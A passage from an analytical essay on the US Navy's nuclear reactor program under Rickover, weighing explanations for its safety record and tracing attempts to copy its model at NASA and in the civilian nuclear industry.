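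He also used Congress to overrule the Navy about surface ships, which Duncan describes in a chapter called "Legislating Nuclear Power into the Fleet". A 1974 law required the Navy's major new warships to have nuclear power unless the President found that this was not in the national interest. Nuclear escorts could keep up with a nuclear carrier for weeks without refueling, but they cost much more, and some admirals wanted a larger number of cheaper ships. Congress dropped the requirement in 1978. The Navy built nine nuclear cruisers and had retired them all by 1999.

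### Fear as a management method

Edward Beach, a submarine captain who admired Rickover and supported him from the start, wrote one of the harshest descriptions of Rickover by a friend in the foreword to Duncan's book. Beach lists "personal dominance, power, invective, and fear" as Rickover's tools. Rickover punished mistakes with unpaid overtime, and contractors called his on-site representatives "Rickover's spies". He removed every potential successor as soon as one emerged.

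Beach and Williams disagree about the purpose of Rickover's interviews. Williams describes them as tests of candor and composure, and recalls that Rickover shortened the front legs of the chair so that the candidate kept sliding forward. Beach thought their only purpose was to establish dominance. He observed that they seldom touched on nuclear engineering and that the people Rickover rejected were as good as those he accepted. If Beach was right, the interviews added little to the staff's earlier screening.

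Strict selection also made experienced officers scarce. Rickover turned away many diesel submariners because he doubted that bold wartime captains could adapt to nuclear technology. After Thresher sank, the Chief of Naval Personnel told the court of inquiry that these rejections had caused a shortage of qualified commanders, although he respected Rickover's reasons. Thresher's captain and second-in-command had both arrived three months before the final trials, and neither had served on a deep-diving submarine of its kind. The selection rules, which were meant to improve reactor safety, may have slightly increased the risk to Thresher.

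Beach defends Rickover by arguing that his faults served the work. Rickover spent whatever it took to get things right and would rip out finished equipment on a mere suspicion that something was wrong. That probably did improve the machinery, but people who fear humiliation have a reason not to report problems. The seven sailors who kept silent at Charleston worked under a different Director three decades later, so one can't simply blame Rickover for their silence. Still, it shows how fear of repercussions can undermine a system that depends on people reporting bad news.

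### Gifts from General Dynamics

In 1985, three years after Rickover retired, the Navy censured him for accepting gifts from General Dynamics, whose Electric Boat shipyard built many of his submarines. Time's *Fresh Fish for Rickover* said a Navy report listed $68,703 worth of gifts, some of which he had demanded. They included diamond earrings and a jade pendant, worth $1,125 together, and $1,871 for cleaning his suits. According to Time, the company billed the government for the jewelry.

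Navy Secretary John Lehman at first dismissed the gifts as "little trinkets", then put a letter of censure in Rickover's file. Time's *Gifts for the Admiral* reported that Lehman also appointed a panel to look into gifts from Newport News, General Electric and Westinghouse, which built Rickover's other ships and his reactors.

Rickover replied that no gift had ever affected his decisions, and his years of fighting General Dynamics over its cost claims are decent evidence for this. Time's *Overrun Silent, Overrun Deep* reported that the company's executives regarded the favors as part of the cost of doing business and of keeping him happy. That looks more like a powerful customer taking what he wanted than like bribery. It was still an abuse of office, and it broke the rule he had given his own representatives, who were not even to dine with contractors.

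Nobody inside the system stopped Rickover from accepting the gifts, because his subordinates were in no position to and the companies depended on his contracts. The gifts became public because federal and congressional investigators were examining General Dynamics over alleged overcharging, and a former executive who had fled to Greece gave them information.

### Who could overrule a Director who was wrong

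Congress protected Rickover early on from the ordinary limits on an officer's career. In 1953 the Navy passed him over for promotion, which would have forced him to retire. The Senate held up the whole list of new admirals until the Navy Secretary ordered a special board to promote him. Congress was probably right about his value, but from then on, any superior who wanted to overrule him knew that Rickover could appeal to people who approved the Navy's budget.

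Two congressional staff members attended the sessions of the Thresher court of inquiry, and one of them had worked for Rickover for six years. Duncan writes that some members of the court expected the two to leak information to Rickover so that he could influence the findings. Relations improved as the inquiry went on.

By 1981 Rickover's age was also a concern. That July, at 81, he directed a test aboard the new submarine La Jolla in which the crew had to reverse the engines suddenly from high speed. The submarine went partly out of control and deeper than planned, but nobody was hurt. Rickover had always insisted on riding new submarines on their first trials, which showed that he would share the crew's risk. It also meant that when he misjudged this test, nobody aboard could easily contradict him. Lehman used the incident in arguing for his retirement.

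Fixed eight-year terms have since kept Directors from staying too long, but they do less about an ordinary technical mistake. The two Secretaries would dismiss a Director over such a mistake only if somebody convinced them that the Director was wrong, and dissents from headquarters engineers go no higher than the Director. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reviews of new designs wouldn't have helped Thresher either, because the rule about steam was an operating procedure for a plant already at sea.

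In that case, the fleet already had the missing knowledge. George Washington's crew was allowed to keep using steam after a shutdown, so a reviewer who compared the two submarines' instructions could have asked why Thresher's crew was not. The reviewer would have needed only access to both sets of instructions and a way to get an answer from someone outside the Director's staff, not a veto.

Charleston raised a milder version of the same problem. Richardson ordered the investigation into his own program, met each of the accused and decided which of them to clear. The Naval Criminal Investigative Service handled the ten worst cases separately. There is no sign that Richardson protected anyone, but he was also judging whether his own office had supervised the site properly.

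### How much drift goes unnoticed

Hampton and Charleston show that people can ignore rules for months or years inside a strong technical authority, even one with frequent inspections and severe penalties. In both cases, most supervisors saw only the written evidence, which looked normal. At Hampton, the Navy's first estimate of how long the misconduct had gone on was far too short.

It is almost impossible to tell from these cases how common such behavior is. Richardson told reporters in 2014 that the previous cheating incident had involved a submarine crew in 2010. Three known cases in eight years, across roughly 80 ships, could mean that misconduct is rare and the Navy catches it, or that the Navy catches only a small part of it. Charleston gives some reason to suspect the second. If the 32 people who knew had each known for two years, there would have been only one report in 64 person-years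 of knowledge. A smaller ring, or one that broke up when its members changed posts, could easily have ended without anyone finding out.

Random checks would give a much better estimate of how common false records are than waiting for scandals. An outside team could visit ships without notice and compare logged tests with the physical traces that real tests leave, such as used chemicals and data stored in the instruments. If the team found no false records on 20 randomly chosen ships, the 95 percent upper limit on the share of ships with detectable falsification would be about 14 percent. If it found none on 60 ships, the limit would be about 5 percent.

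## Competing explanations of the record

Neither the falsified water tests aboard USS Hampton nor the exam cheating at Charleston led to a reactor accident. Either those lapses were too small to matter, or something besides discipline protected the reactors.

The record has roughly four possible explanations. The law may have kept deadlines from influencing safety decisions. The program may have chosen and trained its people unusually well. Its reactors, budget and suppliers may have made the job easier than it looks. Or the Navy may have been lucky, and people may study it because that luck produced a good record.

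### Rickover's own account

In his May 1979 testimony, Rickover complained that people expected him to have a "simple, easy gimmick". An admiral whose conventionally powered ships kept having engineering trouble had once asked him for a copy of one procedure Naval Reactors used to find malfunctioning equipment. The admiral thought it would solve his problem, but it didn't. Rickover told the subcommittee that picking one aspect of his program as the key "will not work", because each element depends on all the others.

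He then went through the elements. The people making decisions must understand the technology. One person must be responsible for everything from research to repair, in both the Navy and the civilian agency. Managers must also face facts and resist the hope that a doubtful design will work out, especially after years of effort on it. Rickover said he had stopped work several times to redesign or rebuild equipment. He gave no examples, but replacing Seawolf's sodium-cooled reactor would be one.

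Rickover wanted conservative design from the beginning. If a basic design has too little margin, he argued, engineers add complications to make up for it, which make the plant less reliable. His plants used simple systems that relied little on automatic control and were meant to withstand expected disturbances without immediate action by the operator.

Rickover's warning is good advice for anyone tempted to copy one procedure, but it is almost impossible to test as an explanation, because he could say that any failed copy had left something out. He also gave some elements more space than others, adding a long supplement on selecting and training operators that he urged the members to read because there was no time to read it aloud. In *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors*, Yang concludes from this testimony and a later article by Rickover that people matter most. That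 may be right, but it singles out one element, which Rickover warned against doing.

### What each explanation predicts

The argument that the law explains the record rests mostly on the Director's long tenure. A manager who expects to leave in two years gets credit for meeting a deadline and will probably be gone when a shortcut causes trouble. A Director with an eight-year term is more likely to still be there, and a Navy Secretary who wants a faster answer cannot, acting alone, remove the Director.

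Matthews (2004) compared leaders' tenures within the Department of Energy in *Safety Management of Complex, High-Hazard Organizations*, a report for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the independent federal body that oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites. He found that most of the department's senior headquarters leaders served only about two years, and that the loss of technical memory led to repeated mistakes. By contrast, he credited the Director's eight-year term with keeping the safety culture at Naval Reactors consistent. If the law explains the record, the office should be as strict in the week before a deployment as in a quiet month. Its standards should be most at risk when a Director is about to leave or hopes for promotion.

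Rickover stressed the importance of people in 1954, long before the law existed. "Everything in this world is done by or through people," he told naval postgraduate students in a speech that Yang's *Rickover and Policy Entrepreneurship* reproduces. He kept project officers in place for four, five or seven years because he thought nobody could contribute much to a technical project in two or three. By 1979 about a quarter of his headquarters engineers had been in the program for more than 20 years. If people explain the record, operators should make few serious mistakes in the first place, and performance should get worse if selection or training weakens, even if the law stays the same.

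The program's favorable conditions included money as well as small reactors. Rickover called it "extremely fortunate" that the Atomic Energy Commission had paid for almost all the early work. A request at the commission needed the approval of five commissioners before it went to the Bureau of the Budget, while a Defense Department request had to pass through about three offices, any of which could cut it. The program also had laboratories that worked only for it and a single customer that couldn't buy its reactors elsewhere. These conditions meant the program could afford to discard suspect equipment.

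If those conditions explain the record, operators should make ordinary mistakes, usually without serious consequences. A former submarine engineering officer describes one such mistake in *Risk-Based Thinking*. While his submarine was moored, he accidentally let the pressure in a coolant loop fall below the minimum for running its pump, even though he was the most experienced engineering officer aboard. He and several sailors spent the next 12 hours correcting the problem. He writes that mistakes were "commonplace", and although one story can't establish how common they were, the crew had time to correct this one.

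Chance is harder to dismiss than the program's leaders suggest. Bowman (2003), in *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science*, attributed the success of Naval Reactors to its culture rather than chance, but the head of a program that had only been lucky could sincerely say the same. Based on the earlier accident counts, a navy no safer than civilian operators of similar reactors would have had a nearly even chance of a clean record. If luck explains the record, naval reactors should have about as many serious near misses as comparable plants, and eventually an accident.

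A good reputation can also discourage scrutiny. After the Columbia accident, NNSA, the agency that houses the civilian half of Naval Reactors, examined itself for similar weaknesses. It left out Naval Reactors because of its "already established and recognized strong safety program". That was probably sensible for a small team with limited time, but NNSA missed a chance to compare Naval Reactors with the rest of the agency by the same method.

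Davis-Besse, a civilian plant in Ohio, shows the risk. Matthews recounts that people considered it the top performer in its region until 2002, when inspectors found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only the stainless steel lining to hold in the pressure.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that some systems will have accidents however well people manage them. He called these accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent.

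Two properties make a system prone to normal accidents. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect each other in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't readily see. The other is tight coupling, meaning that one event leads quickly to the next and leaves little time to step in. At Three Mile Island, the steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, whereas Perrow gave 15 and 30 minutes for two other firms' designs.

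The Three Mile Island accident shows how operators can misread a complex system. A relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. The control room indicator showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. Pressure was rising in one vessel and falling in the core, which made no sense to them. They feared overfilling the system and mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling water. Perrow pointed out that the error became obvious only after people understood what had happened.

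In his view, better training and more safety devices help but can't cover every combination of small failures. He was also pessimistic about warnings. Operators at Davis-Besse had made the same mistake in September 1977, but the plant was running at only about 9 percent of capacity, and they found the stuck valve before it did any damage. An engineer from the reactor's manufacturer wrote a memo suggesting that other plants be told. The memo passed between departments until a colleague asked about it at a water cooler and was told, in effect, that there was no problem. The manufacturer had still not sent the warning when Three Mile Island failed a year and a half after the Davis-Besse event.

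Perrow argued that people missed warnings because power companies were sending the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about 2,000 event reports a year and nobody could tell in advance which of them mattered. He did not blame careless staff. His argument is persuasive about why people miss warnings but weaker as a forecast, because an accident that is bound to happen "at some plant at some time" is consistent with almost any number of years without one.

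### High-reliability organizations

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, started from the opposite observation, that some organizations do dangerous work every day and rarely fail. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, described flight operations on Navy aircraft carriers. They identified several practices that seemed to keep errors rare:

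- **Training never stops.** Nearly everyone aboard is both teaching and learning, so the ship works like "one gigantic school".
- **Anyone can stop the work.** The lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck must suspend operations on seeing a danger, and nobody punishes a false alarm.
- **Changes have to earn their place.** Crews keep proven methods, such as setting some equipment by hand, until a unit has demonstrated something better at sea.

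The researchers also observed a carrier whose preparation had been cut by two weeks to save money. It had to finish training during a difficult exercise, and the risks to its crew were visibly higher.

Most of these carriers ran on Naval Reactors' plants, but they were organized differently from Naval Reactors. Nearly the whole crew of a carrier changed every 40 months or so, and much of what the flight deck crew knew was not written down. Naval Reactors keeps its headquarters engineers for decades and puts everything in writing. If both organizations are highly reliable, neither long tenure nor formal paperwork can be essential to reliability in general. These practices may still suit reactors, where the worst faults develop over years, better than flight decks, where they develop in seconds.

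High-reliability research also has a selection problem. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book from the same tradition, says the project looked at how organizations "with a disposition to fail had not". This approach can identify practices that successful organizations share, but it can't show that failed organizations lacked them.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson raised a more damaging objection in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), arguing that the Berkeley group's cases were not complex and tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart to leave time to correct mistakes, and a carrier in peacetime can delay landings or send aircraft elsewhere. They also noted that carrier landings have a fairly high accident rate compared with many other risky activities.

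Matthews treated Naval Reactors as a high-reliability organization and credited its record largely to technical competence, responsible people, formal discipline and commitment to safety. But he used the office as a model in arguing against looser oversight of weapons sites, and he recommended NASA's comparison as a source on the office. His analysis is a useful description, but it did not test whether those four principles caused the record. He also warned that organizational theorists tend to overlook engineering, such as sound materials and wide margins, and that warning seems especially relevant to Naval Reactors.

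### Sagan's test

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other by looking for near misses in the American nuclear weapons force. The force should have been a good case for high-reliability theory because it had never had an accidental nuclear explosion, its leaders cared a great deal about safety, and it had many backup systems and military discipline.

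He found many examples. One night during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, which ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and a car had to head them off on the runway.

In another case, a backup created the hazard. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland. The bomber's mission included monitoring the radar so that commanders could tell a communications failure from a Soviet attack. If one of the bombs had exploded, the explosion would have looked very much like an attack.

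Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better, although the weapons force had avoided the worst outcome. His method matters for Naval Reactors because the force's clean record looked much less reassuring once he had read the files. The nearest equivalent for naval reactors is GAO's review of incident reports, which supports the office but covered only reactors on land.

### A forgiving reactor in an unforgiving submarine

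Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1999) uses nuclear power as its standard example of a complex, tightly coupled system. Naval reactors are complex too, but if Rickover's description is right, they are less tightly coupled than the plant at Three Mile Island. When a plant doesn't need immediate action, its operators have time to find out that their first guess was wrong.

Dulac and colleagues argue that Perrow was too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, which adds complexity through backup parts. Engineers can also simplify a system or separate its parts. Rickover made much the same point about added complications two years before Perrow's article. The office may have avoided normal accidents partly by building reactors that were less prone to them, so the Navy's record is not good evidence against Perrow.

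The rest of a submarine leaves much less room for error. If the court of inquiry was right, Thresher's loss fits what Perrow called "negative synergy", in which failures together do far more damage than each would alone. Measures that protected the reactor cut the submarine's power just when flooding made it essential, and the crew had only minutes to respond.

Naval Reactors also has an advantage in handling warnings. One office receives the incident reports, knows every plant design and can order every ship to change a procedure, so a memo like the one about Davis-Besse is less likely to get lost. This is an argument for integrated authority and has little to do with tenure. The arrangement can still fail, as it did when George Washington's steam procedure never reached Thresher.

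### What the comparisons favor

Two studies of the submarine force suggest cautious design as an explanation. Bierly, Gallagher and Spender (2008), in *Innovation and Learning in High-Reliability Organizations*, say the US Navy followed a "platform strategy" for its attack submarines, keeping a basic design and changing it module by module. *Innovation and safety in high-risk organizations* (Oxford University Press, 2014) contrasts the US Navy with the Soviet navy, which developed many new types and had at least 15 major accidents after 1963, counting both sunken submarines and badly damaged reactors.

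The Oxford University Press article gives four reasons for the American record: open communication, widely shared power, decision-makers who dealt with several groups, and Rickover's advocacy for safety. With only two countries to compare, it is hard to tell which of these mattered. Widely shared power is also hard to reconcile with Rickover's three decades of accumulating power. The Americans also had an easier task, since their submarines mostly needed to hunt other submarines, while Soviet submarines also had to attack aircraft carriers.

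The Soviet case shows that some of the favorable conditions cannot explain the record on their own. Soviet reactors also had a single customer, state suppliers and an ocean for cooling, and most used pressurized water. The remaining differences include the Soviet program's haste, poor workmanship and willingness to accept thin margins. Rickover had some help in avoiding these problems, especially from Congress, but avoiding them also took his own insistence.

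Thresher allows a comparison between a reactor and the rest of the same submarine. According to Matthews, the Navy's inquiry found that builders had treated the technical specifications for the reactor as mandatory and those for everything else as "goals". The shipyard, the crew and the ocean were the same for both. The main difference was that Naval Reactors enforced its requirements. Although the reactor probably also got more money and attention, and the comparison concerns workmanship rather than accident rates, it is some of the best evidence that the office itself made a difference.

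The law probably did more to preserve Rickover's arrangement than to make it safe. By the time Reagan signed the order in 1982, naval reactors had run for roughly 2,200 reactor-years, more than a quarter of today's total. Rickover held both posts for nearly all of that time, so the dual role may have helped, but no law protected his tenure. SUBSAFE also counts against the legal explanation, because it has no eight-year Director, yet the Navy has not lost a submarine that had received SUBSAFE's full set of upgrades.

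The evidence that skilled and honest people explain the record is stronger for headquarters than for ships' crews. Hampton and Charleston show that selection and training did not reliably produce honest operators. The engineers who chose simple plants with wide margins seem to have made those lapses less dangerous. The explanation from people therefore overlaps with the one from favorable conditions, because a forgiving reactor is partly the work of good engineers. The most likely explanation is that a technically expert office chose conservative designs and had enough power to enforce them. Luck can't plausibly account for the gap between the American and Soviet records, but it could account for much of any gap between the Navy and civilian operators of similar reactors.

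### Evidence that would separate the explanations

More years without an accident would fit all four explanations. Records of smaller decisions and faults would be more useful.

| Explanation | What the records should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal structure | The office approves departures from requirements no more often as a sailing date approaches | Approvals rise before deployments or near the end of a Director's term |
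| People and discipline | Crews make fewer errors than civilian operators, and more when selection or experience declines | Error rates match civilian ones and don't respond to such changes |
| Favorable conditions | Crews make an ordinary number of errors, but few go far | Errors often get past several layers of protection |
| Chance | Serious near misses are as common as at comparable civilian plants | Serious near misses are much rarer over many years |

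The Navy shortened officers' time in nuclear ships to make room for joint posts, which came close to an experiment on the effect of experience. If experience at sea matters as much as McKee believed, errors in reactor departments should have increased in the years after 2000. A researcher with access to the incident reports could check this, provided the office had not changed what it counted as an incident.

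Testing the legal explanation requires a different set of papers. The office's written decisions and dissents should show how often it refused a departure from requirements and how close the ship was to sailing each time. Files from before and after 1982 would be especially useful, because they would show whether a protected term made Directors stricter than Rickover had been without one.

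## Attempts to copy the model in other organizations

Several organizations have borrowed rules, methods or people from the nuclear Navy, usually after a disaster of their own, but none copied the whole arrangement. The differences between the copies make them rough natural experiments. However, most of the reforms also came with new managers, more money and a workforce that remembered the disaster well, so the effect of the copying is hard to isolate.

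### The Columbia board's recommendation

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and made a hole in the left wing. Tanks had shed foam on earlier flights, and managers had come to accept it.

Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, told Congress that September that the board wanted one management change that would fix as many of NASA's problems as possible. Under this change, engineers with no stake in cost or schedule would own the shuttle's top-level technical requirements and all waivers to them. According to the House Committee on Science's hearing record, *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003), the shuttle was flying with more than 3,200 waivers, and over 1,000 of them had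 gone unreviewed for more than a decade.

Gehman based his case on how hard such dangers are to notice. Earlier expert panels had also missed the significance of the foam, and when his own board looked for other serious hazards that NASA had waived, it found about half a dozen. He thought reviewers would catch such hazards reliably only if they had nothing to gain from a launch. He also reported that every senior manager denied there was schedule pressure, while every worker on the shuttle project described a great deal of it. The board did not, however, conclude that schedule pressure had caused the accident.

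The design owed more to SUBSAFE than to Naval Reactors. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *A Look Ahead* (2003) lists separating technical authority from the management of schedules and cost as one mark of a high-reliability organization. Naval Reactors combines these roles at the top. SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* reports that Admiral Bowman told Congress he was both the director of his program and its chief safety officer. The board admired the office's habits, such as insisting that people air minority opinions. But it was trying to fix an agency that already combined these roles and had lost two crews under that arrangement, so SUBSAFE was the more natural model for the organization chart.

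The board left the details to NASA. The new authority would be outside the shuttle program but inside the agency. Gehman expected it to need extra staff, funded by Congress, with their own career paths. The board also predicted that NASA's vigilance would fade as memories of the accident faded. Since NASA answers only to the White House and Congress, the board thought they would have to enforce the changes. It asked for annual progress reports to Congress, a much weaker requirement than a law that fixes who holds the authority.

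### Warrants for individual engineers

An internal NASA team agreed that the agency's safety and engineering organizations "lack authority and independence". In 2004 Administrator Sean O'Keefe brought in a retired rear admiral, Walter Cantrell, to help establish and lead the new authority, SpaceNews reported. O'Keefe called creating the authority one of the board's most difficult organizational recommendations.

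NASA's Administrator delegated technical authority to the chief engineer instead of creating a new department. The chief engineer passed parts of it to named experts called technical warrant holders. Some warrants covered a system, such as the shuttle orbiter or its propulsion, and others covered an engineering discipline across the agency. A warrant belonged to the person rather than to the job. Warrant holders set the technical requirements in their area and approved or refused departures from them. They relied on a network of "trusted agents" around the agency for information.

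NASA's warrant holders could not report to a program manager, and they charged their time to a pool of money at headquarters, so a program couldn't cut their funding. By April 2005 NASA was presenting this arrangement to Congress and the public as an independently funded engineering "conscience", in the words of Government Executive's *Management Makeover* (2005). However, a warrant holder's authority equaled a program manager's only on questions of human safety. If the two disagreed about safety, the dispute could go to headquarters.

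NASA copied the independence and the separate funding, but not the large permanent organization that supports decisions at Naval Reactors. A warrant holder at NASA had only a network of helpers whose careers were in other parts of the agency.

### Why NASA changed it within two years

Michael Griffin replaced O'Keefe in April 2005. After that summer's shuttle flight, the first since Columbia, he and NASA's chief engineer moved the new authority from individual warrant holders to the existing engineering departments at the field centers and to a chief engineer for each project.

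In *The Role of Governance*, an essay from about 2007, Griffin argued that program managers and engineers need separate chains of command because otherwise one side will always dominate. But he wanted the engineers who did the technical work to be clearly responsible for it. The warrant system gave that responsibility to a small number of people spread across the agency. Griffin's system worked through the center directors, who already commanded most of NASA's engineers.

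In emails to senior staff in early 2006, Griffin described what each group would do before a flight. The technical authority would certify that the requirements were good enough for safe operation. The program manager would certify that the vehicle met them, and the safety office would certify that the program manager had complied. This division of work is close to SUBSAFE's, arguably closer than the warrants had been. Griffin had to write again a few weeks later because some engineering managers thought they now owned every requirement, including those for what a mission should achieve.

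The center directors were the weak point because their centers need work from the programs to keep people employed. An engineer who holds up a program may therefore be holding up a customer of the center. NASA required that people with technical authority have funding independent of the program, according to its *Technical Authority FAQs*, but the center still has an interest in getting the next project.

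The authority's first big test came in 2006, when program managers wanted to launch the shuttle mission STS-121. The chief engineer and the safety chief objected because foam might come off small ramps on the outside of the tank. Griffin, the Administrator, heard their appeal and decided to launch. The two men accepted this partly because the crew of a damaged shuttle could have waited for rescue aboard the International Space Station. The mission went well, and Griffin later cited the episode as proof that the process worked. It did work in the sense that a safety objection reached the top of the agency in time to affect the decision. But Griffin had also promised to finish the space station and retire the shuttle by 2010. Technical and program authority were separate at lower levels but combined at the top, as they are at Naval Reactors, and the Administrator who held both had no protected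 term.

No shuttle crew died in the 22 flights after Columbia, but that is weak evidence that the reform worked. Two crews had died in the first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of flying 22 more without losing a crew was about two in three.

### Starliner

A better test came after the shuttle retired, with Starliner, a capsule Boeing built to carry astronauts to the space station. On its first crewed flight, in June 2024, several thrusters failed as it approached the station, and the capsule lost full control of its motion. The crew and controllers regained control and docked. NASA eventually sent Starliner home empty, and the two astronauts returned in March 2025 on a SpaceX capsule.

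NASA's technical authorities were in place throughout the Starliner program. But Administrator Jared Isaacman said in February 2026 that the wish to have two companies flying astronauts had influenced engineering decisions, according to NASA. In a letter to staff, quoted by NASASpaceflight (2026), he wrote that advocacy for the program had "exceeded reasonable bounds" and put the crew at risk. Witnesses told investigators that many people believed the program's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. More than 30 scheduled launch attempts had added to the pressure.

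The failure was mostly due to NASA's lack of knowledge. NASA had bought Starliner under a contract that left much of the engineering to Boeing. Investigators called this a "limited touch" approach and concluded that it had left NASA without enough understanding of the system to certify it with confidence, Aerospace America reported. NASA had also approved variances from its requirements, and parts of the propulsion system could operate outside tested limits. Engineers with the power to refuse departures from requirements can't use it if nobody notices the departures. Naval Reactors avoids much of this problem by controlling the design itself and keeping its own people at the factories.

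The loss of control and the costs met NASA's threshold for its most serious class of mishap, and the costs exceeded it by a factor of 100. But NASA declared no mishap at the time, partly out of concern for the program's reputation. The program at first investigated itself. SpaceQ quotes the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created in 1968 after the Apollo 1 fire, as finding that this showed "a diffusion of safety accountability". Scientific American reports that staff outside Boeing and the crew program felt excluded from discussions during the flight.

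People argued for months, sometimes unprofessionally, about whether the astronauts should come home in Starliner. NASA eventually chose the safer capsule, even though doing so considerably embarrassed both the agency and Boeing. In the shuttle program before 2003, the objectors might well have lost such an argument.

### NASA's technical authority in 2026

NASA's rules still divide technical authority among the engineering, safety and medical chiefs. The chiefs can approve or refuse changes to the requirements they are responsible for, while program managers remain responsible for safe results. NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer* describes the authority as passing from the Administrator through the associate administrator, the agency's top civil servant, to the three chiefs.

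Until 2026 NASA's associate administrator also supervised the mission directorates, which run the programs, so the chief engineer's power came through an official responsible for getting missions flown. In May 2026 Isaacman began supervising the directorates directly and made the associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, chief engineer as well. In *A Message From Administrator Jared Isaacman*, Isaacman (2026) argued that this would let Kshatriya advise with "maximum objectivity", in keeping with the Columbia board's conclusions. Isaacman also promised the centers money for their basic capabilities whatever missions they were working on, which would make their engineers less dependent on the programs.

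On paper, this separates programs from engineering more cleanly than before. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* (2026) quotes Scott Pace, a senior NASA official under Griffin, as saying it "looks reasonable" and reflects past lessons. But the agency's chief engineer now has another very large job, which includes supervising the center directors. Isaacman also asked Kshatriya to strengthen the technical authorities with a bias toward "rigorous impatience", which is an odd instruction because their work sometimes requires making others wait.

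Isaacman gave Kshatriya 60 days to recommend how to align the technical authorities while preserving their independence, and whether to add one for flight operations. In October, NASA (2026) named the astronaut Christina Koch acting deputy chief engineer, starting November 1. Koch flew around the Moon on Artemis II earlier in the year, so she has depended on the office's decisions herself.

The safety panel was still worried in its report on 2025, which asked for technical authority with assured independence from cost and schedule, consistent standards, enough resources and lasting support from leaders, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026). The panel expected NASA's workforce to fall to about 15,000 by the end of 2026, the smallest since 1960. The authority has survived for more than 20 years, but Griffin could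 redesign it by email and Isaacman by a letter to staff. An executive order that only Congress can change protects Naval Reactors from such revisions.

### Navy-trained operators at Three Mile Island

The civilian nuclear industry started borrowing from Rickover years before NASA did, mainly by hiring people he had trained. All four men in the control room when the Three Mile Island accident began on March 28, 1979, had come from the nuclear Navy.

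Navy-trained operators brought with them the habit of keeping the pressurizer from filling with water. The pressurizer is a tank in a pressurized-water reactor that holds a cushion of steam above the water to absorb changes in pressure. If water fills the tank, the system "goes solid", and a small change in temperature or flow can then cause a pressure spike big enough to damage pipes. Navy instructors taught operators to avoid this almost above all else. The rule makes sense on a submarine because the reactor is small and gives off relatively little heat after it shuts down.

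The Three Mile Island reactor was far larger, and an hour after shutdown its fuel was still producing roughly 30 to 50 megawatts of heat. The core was slowly running dry, but the water level in the pressurizer rose. Within about five minutes, the operators cut back the emergency pumps because they feared the system would fill completely with water, which could burst a pipe.

The Navy was not solely to blame. The plant's own procedures told operators not to let the system go solid, and the presidential commission on the accident, headed by the mathematician John Kemeny, found their civilian training badly deficient. The manufacturer had not passed on the warning from Davis-Besse. Still, the case suggests that Navy-trained people are not enough to copy the model. The operators applied a rule meant for one kind of reactor to another, and the engineers who could have told them when to break it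 were still at Naval Reactors.

### Rickover's report on the plant's owner

General Public Utilities (GPU), which owned Three Mile Island, wanted to restart the site's undamaged reactor. It had put its nuclear plants under a new subsidiary, GPU Nuclear, and in 1983 it asked Rickover to judge whether the subsidiary was competent to run them. He was 83 and had been retired for almost two years.

Rickover and several former colleagues examined GPU Nuclear for the qualities he had demanded of his own program: standards that rise with time, enough in-house expertise to avoid depending on contractors, willingness to face facts, respect for even small amounts of radiation, and the ability to learn from experience. In November 1983 he reported that the company had the competence and integrity to operate the reactor safely.

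The report shows which parts of the Naval Reactors model Rickover thought a private company could copy. Nearly all of them concerned people and management. He did not ask for a law to protect the company's safety staff, or for a director the company couldn't fire.

It was weaker as an independent evaluation, because the company had asked for it and badly needed a favorable answer, and one of the company's senior executives, Philip Clark, was a veteran of Naval Reactors. That same month, a federal grand jury indicted Metropolitan Edison, the GPU subsidiary that had run the plant in 1979, over falsified tests of how much coolant was leaking from the reactor before the accident. Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty to one count and no contest to six others in February 1984. The operators' faked readings closely resemble those aboard Hampton more than 20 years later.

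The Nuclear Regulatory Commission allowed the restart in 1985, after years of hearings. The reactor then ran until 2019 without a serious accident. That record is consistent with Rickover's judgment, but nearly every other American reactor of the period also avoided one.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The nuclear power industry's most successful borrowing from Naval Reactors was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The companies that operated nuclear plants founded and funded it in late 1979, within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident, and based it in Atlanta. Its first president was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral who had been the first captain of Nautilus, and many of its early staff also came from the nuclear Navy.

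The political scientist Joseph Rees wrote the main study of it, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to why competitors agreed to police one another. After Three Mile Island, executives believed that another meltdown anywhere in the country could close all their plants, so even the safest company had good reason to care about the worst one. Federal law also makes every reactor owner contribute to compensation if the damages from an accident exceed the plant's own insurance.

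INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years, including experienced people from other companies. The team watches the work for a week or two, compares it with INPO's standards and lists what needs fixing. INPO also collects reports of equipment trouble and mistakes from all the plants and distributes the lessons, something the industry had failed to do with the stuck valve at Davis-Besse. According to Rees, the Navy veterans were also trying to replace an attitude that utilities had brought from coal plants, where it was normal to run equipment until it broke.

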